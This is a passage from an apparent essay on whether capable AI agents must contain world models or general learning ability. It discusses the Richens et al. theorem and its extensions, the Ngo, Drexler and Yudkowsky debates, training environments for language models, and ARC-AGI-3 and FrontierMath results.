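An agent that doesn't plan may still need to know how its world works. Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for things as different as video generators and simulators. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that even a policy may contain one implicitly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise and proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent must contain such a model.

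The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions. The probability of moving to a given next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, and it doesn't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The world model is the full list of these probabilities, or a close approximation to it.

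The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach a particular state, or take a particular action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can form a sequence, which has depth *n* if it contains *n* sub-goals. A composite goal allows alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by following a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

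The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success only has to satisfy

$$P_{\text{agent}} \geq (1 - \delta)\, P_{\text{best}}$$

where *P*<sub>best</sub> is the best chance that any policy could achieve and δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent has to succeed at least 40% of the time. This limits the agent's regret, so researchers call it a regret bound.

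The proof works by giving the agent choices and observing what it does first. Suppose a push opens a sticky door with probability 0.65, but the observer doesn't know this. The door closes again after each attempt. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Press a red button first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times.
- Press a blue button first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

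The buttons have no effect on the door. They only show which alternative the agent has chosen. The observer starts with a low *k* and raises it:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | Blue |
| 6 | 49% | 51% | Blue |
| 7 | 74% | 26% | Red |

A perfect agent switches from blue to red when *k* reaches 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.70, fairly close to the true 0.65. With 100 attempts, the switch would come at 65 and the estimate would be 0.65. The observer can repeat this for every state, action and possible result to reconstruct the whole model from the agent's choices alone.

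An imperfect agent sometimes switches at the wrong point. If δ is 0.2, the agent can choose red at *k* = 6, because a 49% chance is more than 80% of a 51% chance, and the estimate would then be 0.60. It can't choose red at *k* = 5, because 25% is less than 80% of 75%.

Richens and colleagues proved that the error in each estimated probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1 - p)}{(n - 1)(1 - \delta)}}$$

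where *p* is the true probability. Ten attempts at the door make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt involves reaching the door and getting the right result, and the button adds one more sub-goal. For a perfect agent, the error is then at most 0.15. With 100 attempts, or depth 201, the limit falls to about 0.05. An agent that can reliably achieve longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its world.

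The agent may still know little about rare events. If a push has a 1% chance of breaking the door, the limit on the error at depth 21 is about 3 percentage points, three times the probability. A competent agent could ignore this danger, and doing so would matter only in a new situation where a broken door had serious consequences.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Suppose all the buttons in a room have the same chance of turning on a light. An agent that wants the light on immediately can press any of them and do as well as possible, whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer the chance from its choice. Richens and colleagues proved in general that nobody can recover the world's probabilities from the choices of a perfect agent with only immediate goals.

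The researchers tested the method on a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and the researchers used its choices to estimate the probabilities of each action's outcomes. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in these estimates fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. But the researchers had built these agents to plan with explicit world models, so the experiment tests how well the method recovers a model and provides no independent evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

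### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

Real agents rarely see everything relevant, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases.

δ must be less than one half to rule out agents that act at random. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons succeeds half the time, whatever *k* is. Even the best policy can't do better than succeed every time, so the coin-tosser always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we can't learn anything about the door from its choices. A better agent has to favour the more likely alternative whenever the difference is large enough. In one of Cifuentes' illustrations, 20 attempts give an estimate of 0.30 for an event with a true probability of 0.35, and the estimate could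 also have been 0.25 or 0.35.

The result for agents with limited sight holds even if every state looks the same, so that the agent never knows where it is. The agent can wander at random and will eventually reach the door as often as it needs to, because the goals have no deadline. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it chooses between the buttons. It can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

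Cifuentes pointed out that this depends on how one describes the goals. If the goals referred to what the agent sees and every state looked the same, the agent could act perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying world. Adding a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Real agents usually have limited time and have to judge success by what they can observe, so the extension is less reassuring about them than it first sounds.

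Cifuentes also showed that much simpler choices are enough. Suppose the agent can aim either for the door to open on one push or for it to stay shut on several pushes in a row. If the door has a 20% chance of opening on each push, a perfect agent will aim for it to stay shut seven times, which has a 21% chance, rather than open once. But it will aim for the door to open once rather than stay shut eight times, which has a 17% chance. An observer can infer from these two choices that the probability of opening is between about 19% and 20%. This makes the theorem harder to dismiss as a result about peculiar goals, though the agent still has to be good at long sequences.

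### Information without deliberation

Richens and colleagues concluded that no training method can produce a general agent without also giving it a world model. This follows from their theorem, given their definition of a general agent. But the world model may be only information that an observer can extract from the policy. As they acknowledge, the proof doesn't show that the agent consults it or predicts anything before acting.

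Block's lookup table would contain a world model in this sense if its makers had filled it with good enough choices. An observer could work out how likely doors were to open by questioning the table, although the table would only look up each reply. Premise 2 can therefore be true even if the theorem holds, because a policy of stored responses can contain a world model if the responses cover enough goals.

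The theorem applies only to agents that succeed at many different goals, so it guarantees nothing about OpenAI Five, which always had the goal of winning the match, or a spider, which can't take an instruction to build its web in a different order. It is more relevant to a household robot or an office assistant that has to accept new instructions.

In principle, an accurate model of an environment is enough to find a good policy for any clearly defined goal in it. An agent trained on a fairly small set of simple goals might therefore already store the information it needs for many others. It would still need some way to use that information for a goal it had not practised, and planning would help with this.

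Richens and colleagues suggested that selection may similarly have favoured animals with a model of their surroundings, because animals have to choose correctly the first time when a mistake could kill them. Flexible behaviour could then evolve without any special pressure from social life or scarce food. This application of the theorem is speculative, since animals have deadlines and pursue a limited range of goals.

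The theorem is also about new goals in a familiar environment, whereas most of the failures in Go, CoinRun and the beetles' scrubland came from changes in the situation. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a new environment requires more knowledge than achieving new goals in an old one, because the agent needs to know what causes what. Suppose a lamp always lights when a door opens. A list of probabilities may not show which controls the other, and an agent may not need to know until someone rewires the room.

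They also acknowledge that some parts of the real world may be too complex or unpredictable for an agent to model in advance. In those parts, a fixed policy can't guarantee success at long tasks, and the agent has to learn while it acts.

### The case for dense experience

Some researchers think explicit models and rules matter much less than this suggests. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, because an agent can keep looking at it and reacting instead of predicting it. The goose steering its egg is a good example of such reacting. Richens and colleagues accept that the success of agents trained without explicit models has largely supported Brooks, but they add that these agents may have learned models implicitly.

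Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argued more broadly in *Direct Fit to Nature* that brains and artificial networks, with their vast numbers of adjustable connections, can do without the simple rules scientists usually look for. Such rules explain the data at hand and also hold elsewhere. If a network's experience is dense enough, almost any new case will fall between cases it has already encountered, so it can respond by interpolating, or filling in the gaps. Hasson and colleagues compared this to evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without understanding either.

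Suppose a network learns the relation between the angle of a throw and how far the ball travels from thousands of throws between 20° and 60°. It can predict the result at 43.7° accurately without containing any law of motion. At 85° it may be badly wrong, while a physicist who knows the law can still calculate the answer. Hasson and colleagues accepted that direct fit is poor at this kind of extrapolation, but claimed that brains and networks rarely need it because wide experience turns most problems into interpolation.

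This is close to premises 1 and 2, and it explains much of the evidence, including why the robot hand and AdA improved with more varied training. Millidge also thought that networks generalise well when their data is plentiful and reasonably representative, because the world contains recurring patterns.

"Between" is harder to define when a situation has many features. Chess has too many possible positions for training to cover them evenly. A new position is close to familiar ones only if the network represents it in terms of the right patterns, such as a trapped king or an undefended piece. Finding these patterns is a large part of the skill, but the argument from interpolation assumes the network already has them. The argument also risks the same circularity as premise 3 if the only evidence that a case lies between others is that the network handles it.

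A network may learn to look ahead through dense experience, so direct fit and planning are not necessarily alternatives. Leela's network learned from an enormous number of practice games, and the patterns it uses apparently include where a piece will stand two moves from now.

A change to the rules would show how much the network still depends on that experience, as it would for Deep Blue. Jenner and colleagues found 22 parts of Leela's network, spread through its 15 layers, that follow the knight's ordinary move. If knights started to move three squares in one direction instead of two, the network would probably go on looking ahead to the old knight moves until further training changed those parts.

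## How far skill-by-skill training reaches in demanding work

If the rules of chess changed, developers could retrain Leela's network on the new ones. According to the strong version of the claim, they could do something similar for all the work people do. They would train AI on each kind of task in science, engineering and management, and retrain it whenever the work changed, so no agent would have to master a new kind of task by itself. This requires enough practice material for every task, and work that divides into tasks that stay the same long enough to be worth training on.

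### Why a chief executive is hard to train

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo was confident that task-by-task training would produce superhuman self-driving cars before a more general approach did. He thought it might also automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, if developers could gather the right data. He gave the chief executive's job as an example of one it would not automate.

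A chief executive decides where the company is going, whom to hire and what to say in speeches. Each decision depends on the company's industry, size and culture, its competitors and governments, and how all of these will change over decades. OpenAI could give its agents unlimited practice at Dota because Dota is a program, but nobody can simulate a company and the world around it in enough detail to give an agent similar practice at running one.

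Developers could try to learn from real chief executives instead, but there are too few of them. Complete records of 10,000 chief executives who each made 20 major decisions a year for ten years would contain 2 million decisions, whereas OpenAI Five's experience amounts to about 470 million whole games. Many of the decisions would also take years to succeed or fail, and luck would affect the results.

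Ngo allowed that an enormous engineering effort, helped by other specialised AIs, might train an AI directly to run a company. But he expected developers to succeed sooner with an agent that learned to plan and adapt in simulations where data is plentiful, and then applied those abilities to the job. He cited humans as a precedent, since they can run companies even though their distant ancestors never did.

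Since he wrote this in 2020, language models have learned from business books, court records and news reports, which contain a great deal of second-hand experience of running companies. This eases the shortage of data, but it doesn't make task-by-task training sufficient, because a model that turns such reading into good decisions is generalising from one kind of task to another.

### Services that develop new services

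In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the technology researcher Eric Drexler made the contrary case. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a task such as translation. Together they could eventually cover every task people want done, because one service would develop new ones as new kinds of work appeared.

Drexler's proposal separates learning from competence, which people tend to treat as one ability because a person learns a job and does it with the same brain. An AI company can train a system in one place and use it in another. It can also pool experience, as when a fleet of self-driving cars contributes to training one driving system. The system that does the work then needs no general ability to learn.

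He also thought the best way to build a broad ability was to combine focused ones. Engineering design is one of his examples of planning that divides into smaller tasks. For a bridge, one service might propose shapes, another calculate the loads and a third estimate the cost, while people choose between the results. He saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. On this view, a human chief executive would stay in charge and use the services for advice, which avoids Ngo's hard case without solving it.

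A system that can develop a service for any new task looks much like a general intelligence. Drexler accepted this, equating general intelligence with the general ability to develop new capabilities and presenting his system of AI services as a model of it. His proposal therefore supports competence without general intelligence only for the individual services. By Chollet's standard, the whole system's intelligence would depend on how much data and effort it needed to develop each new service.

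The parts may also be hard to separate. A company that plans to expand abroad should hire different people from one that plans to sell itself, so a hiring service needs information about the company's strategy. That strategy also depends on who is available to hire. Such cases resemble the combination withheld from the grid-world agent, where the right use of each familiar part depended on the others.

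### Proving a theorem and doing research

Mathematics should be easier to train for than management. Yudkowsky conceded part of the strong claim for mathematics when he allowed that a "shallow mind" might prove the ABC Conjecture with memorised patterns and deep search. He was imagining a scenario in which aliens would save the world in exchange for a machine-readable proof. He later added that AI might even prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, without contradicting his views.

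Skill-by-skill training could plausibly work for formal proof because a computer can check every step, giving the system exact feedback without waiting for a person. A separate search program, like the one in AlphaZero, can also select which lines of proof to pursue. And a proof establishes its theorem even if nobody understands it.

Ngo hoped that AI could help in a similar way with alignment research, the study of how to make powerful AI do what people intend. Yudkowsky denied that a shallow theorem-prover was much evidence for this. He argued that people would have to understand and judge the results, since no program can check them. The AI would have to come up with hypotheses and experiments, as in other sciences, and also think about AI programming and human psychology. He allowed for an intermediate case, an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor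 run. This would be significantly less demanding than active science, because the AI would not have to work out how to produce the evidence it needed.

Ngo saw these differences as matters of degree. He thought an agent could have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about causes and effects, depending on its training data. Yudkowsky thought that people who don't know what theorem-proving involves will overestimate how separable it is from other skills. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any conscious being can both see and hear.

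They did roughly agree that you can detect a shallow skill by testing the system slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Yudkowsky's example was a language model that can calculate 27 × 18 but can't find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He immediately added that Codex, OpenAI's programming model of that year, had shown that these two abilities are very close together.

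### The moon landing

The moon landing is a popular example of what general intelligence adds. Human brains evolved without selection for calculating orbits, yet people built a rocket, flew to the moon and came back. On this view, a general ability to solve problems made up for the lack of relevant evolutionary training.

The reply is that the people who did this were well prepared. Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the rocket, had already built rockets for Nazi Germany. His engineers relied on centuries of mathematics, chemistry and metalworking. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that human achievements generally depend on such accumulated culture, and that individuals without it solve problems rather badly. If so, the engineers of the 1960s got something like training data for much of their work from other people.

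Yudkowsky himself does not think humans are fully general. He said that if we were, we would be as good at coding as at football or running (quoted in Quintin Pope, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, 2023). He and Ngo disagree about how much of the gap between people and other animals comes from a better way of thinking. Ngo pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and that the two species separated fairly recently. He therefore preferred to explain the gap by a range of small adaptations and the culture they made possible.

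The reply from culture supports the strong claim by making a human expert look more like a collection of trained skills. But it can't explain the whole achievement. The first person to solve a problem can't have learned the solution from anyone else, and many parts of the spacecraft were the first of their kind. Learning from a culture is also demanding. Within a few years, a young engineer who joined the project could go from studying textbooks to designing something no textbook described, which is efficient learning by any definition that measures it.

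### Training environments for language models

By 2025, the dispute was about how AI companies train language models. After pretraining on text, a model practises in purpose-built environments. One might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program filled with invented data, with tasks such as preparing a financial forecast and a way of scoring the results. The model attempts each task several times and learns from the scores. Companies repeat this across coding, web browsing, office work and other fields.

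Skill-by-skill training is reinforcement learning on a large scale, but it depends heavily on pretraining. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy recalled an early OpenAI project to train agents to use web pages with a mouse and keyboard. Agents that clicked more or less at random earned too few rewards to learn from. Today's versions start from a language model, so they are only a partial test of evolutionary-style training: they learned from human text before they practised anything.

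Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* treats the industry that builds training environments as evidence that current AI models are poor learners, since people don't rehearse every piece of software they might need. Patel argues that teaching models Excel in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close. He makes the same point about robots. People can learn to operate today's robot hardware by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. Robots still can't learn as people do, so companies compensate by collecting examples of dishwashing and laundry-folding from a thousand different homes.

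One reply is that it is more efficient to teach a model a common skill once and then copy the model than to have every copy learn the skill again. Patel accepted this for tools such as web browsers, but thought that people who make this argument underestimate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a network could easily be trained to do that. Patel objected that it would not be worth building a training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task. He concluded that no fixed set of skills could automate even a single job.

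His inference from what companies do is fairly weak, since a company may teach spreadsheet skills directly just because that is the quickest way to improve its product. The macrophage example is harder to answer because it is a smaller version of Ngo's problem, with too many tasks and too little data for each.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, accepted that models trained on a few narrow environments become unreliable outside them. But they predicted that reinforcement learning on thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Their company, Mechanize, builds and sells training environments, so it would profit if they were right. They based the prediction on language models, which developers had to adjust separately for each task before GPT-3. Training on much more text largely removed that need.

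To estimate how much training work would be required, Barnett and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each problem would need about six years to do them all without a break. Companies would need roughly 1,000 times as much work, or 6,000 years of tasks, to spend as much computing power on reinforcement learning as they spend on pretraining. The researchers rounded this up to 10,000 years, about the total human effort that went into a major video game such as *Grand Theft Auto V*.

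They proposed to get most of these tasks by having models rebuild existing software. The model receives a detailed specification, and its program passes if it behaves exactly like the original. This would reward careful reading, recovery from mistakes and steady work on projects that take people months.

DeepMind's AdA gives some support to the prediction, because agents trained on a larger pool of tasks did better on new ones. But the new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. The comparison with GPT-3 is also imperfect, because internet text covers almost every subject, whereas copying software mostly teaches programming. Barnett and colleagues doubted that copying software would make models competent at high-level management or at planning outside software.

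Training environments also have to resemble real work. *Some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* gives the example of repairing computer systems. In a real company, a dozen services may depend on each other and break in different ways. An agent that has practised only on tidy systems with one broken part may learn to solve the exercises and little else.

Neither the success nor the failure of Mechanize's prediction would support the strong claim. If the prediction comes true, a model that has practised in enough environments will be able to learn to recognise one laboratory's macrophages from a few examples. The biologist would then have her assistant, but it would be a fast learner of unfamiliar tasks, which is much of what people mean by general intelligence. If the prediction fails, the model will lack thousands of small skills that the job requires.

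### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet helped to design, is a set of small computer games that tests how quickly an agent learns something unfamiliar. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game is played on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, and the player presses a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. They kept 110 of the 135 games private.

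An agent scores more if it needs fewer actions. For each level it completes, its score is

$$\text{level score} = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful human player needed and *a* is the number the agent needed. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

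At the launch in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The harsh scoring formula only partly explains this. Completing just the first level of a five-level game at human speed earns 6.7%, so the models can't have done even that in most games. Human players did much better, but when the Foundation says people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

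The Foundation also tested the effect of preparing a model for such games with a harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it can keep from earlier turns and which tools it can use. Researchers designed harnesses for three of the public games, and the Foundation then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. This is the pattern one would expect from stored skill, although here people had put some of the skill into the harness. The Foundation concluded that language models could reason well only in fields where they had enough knowledge and had practised with exact feedback.

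Six months later, this conclusion looked much less secure. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored up to 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. The Standard harness gives all models the same simple interface and lets them carry forward whatever notes they choose to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress older material to make room. ARC Prize ran Astra with different amounts of reasoning:

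| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was misleading because Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7%.

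OpenAI had already complained that the usual test underestimated Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that Sol had solved long-standing mathematical problems, such as the cycle double cover conjecture, yet scored poorly on these games. In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard got past the first level. When OpenAI let Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress older material, it finished all six levels. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the result makes sense, because an agent that loses track of what it has worked out has to discover the rules again. The settings also contain no strategies for particular games, unlike the harnesses the Foundation tested in the spring.

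Astra did more than repeat moves it had learned in training. On the Standard harness, it wrote compact, code-like notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. In a separate test that let it run programs, it wrote software for a maze game with guards. It started with a route-finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is decision-time planning with a world model that Astra built during the game, and also a good example of Dennett's tools for thinking, since Astra's pretraining included human writing and code.

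With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, said on OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was a step change both in solving unfamiliar environments and in how efficiently it learned to solve them.

But the score counts only actions taken during the test, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes earlier experience into account, and Astra started with an enormous amount. Someone who has played thousands of puzzle games may also learn the next one quickly. The Foundation had warned in the spring that a developer can generate huge numbers of similar games for training, and that a model may then need little new learning in the test. It suspected that this had happened with the two earlier versions of the test, which used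 static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had used the correct code for the puzzles' colours in its reasoning without being told it.

The private games are meant to differ from the public ones, so simple memorisation probably does not explain Astra's success. Astra may instead have a broad skill at small puzzle games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Still, working out an unknown goal in an unfamiliar game is much harder to explain by stored responses than anything OpenAI Five did.

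### Hard mathematics and open research

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best models solved very few of the problems, but scores have since risen a great deal.

This shows that trained models can now do mathematics that is difficult for specialists. It doesn't show whether they do it as Yudkowsky's shallow mind would or with a deeper understanding that would carry over to other fields, since either could produce a correct answer. The evidence is also limited to questions that have definite answers and that people had already decided were worth asking.

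Research leaves more of those decisions to the researcher. Suppose agents receive the question behind an unpublished machine-learning paper and do all the engineering needed to investigate it, but the paper's authors reject the result.

Such an outcome would fit the idea that training works best where feedback is exact. A model can practise writing programs millions of times, and each one either runs or crashes, but it takes judgement to decide whether a set of experiments answers an open question. The authors might favour their own approach, because they would already have answered the question. Even a reliable failure would not show whether the agents lacked practice in judging research or some more general ability.

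A company could try to train this judgement directly by paying experts to score the results. Suppose it used 600,000 research questions, the same as the number of mathematics problems in DeepSeek-R1's training, and each result took an expert five hours to assess. Scoring one attempt at each question would take 3 million hours, or about 1,500 people working full-time for a year. Scoring ten attempts at each would take about 15,000 people. The company could use another model to do the scoring, as Google DeepMind did when SIMA 2 practised in a new game. But that model would need the same judgement, and if it accepted weak research, training would teach the agents to produce more of it.
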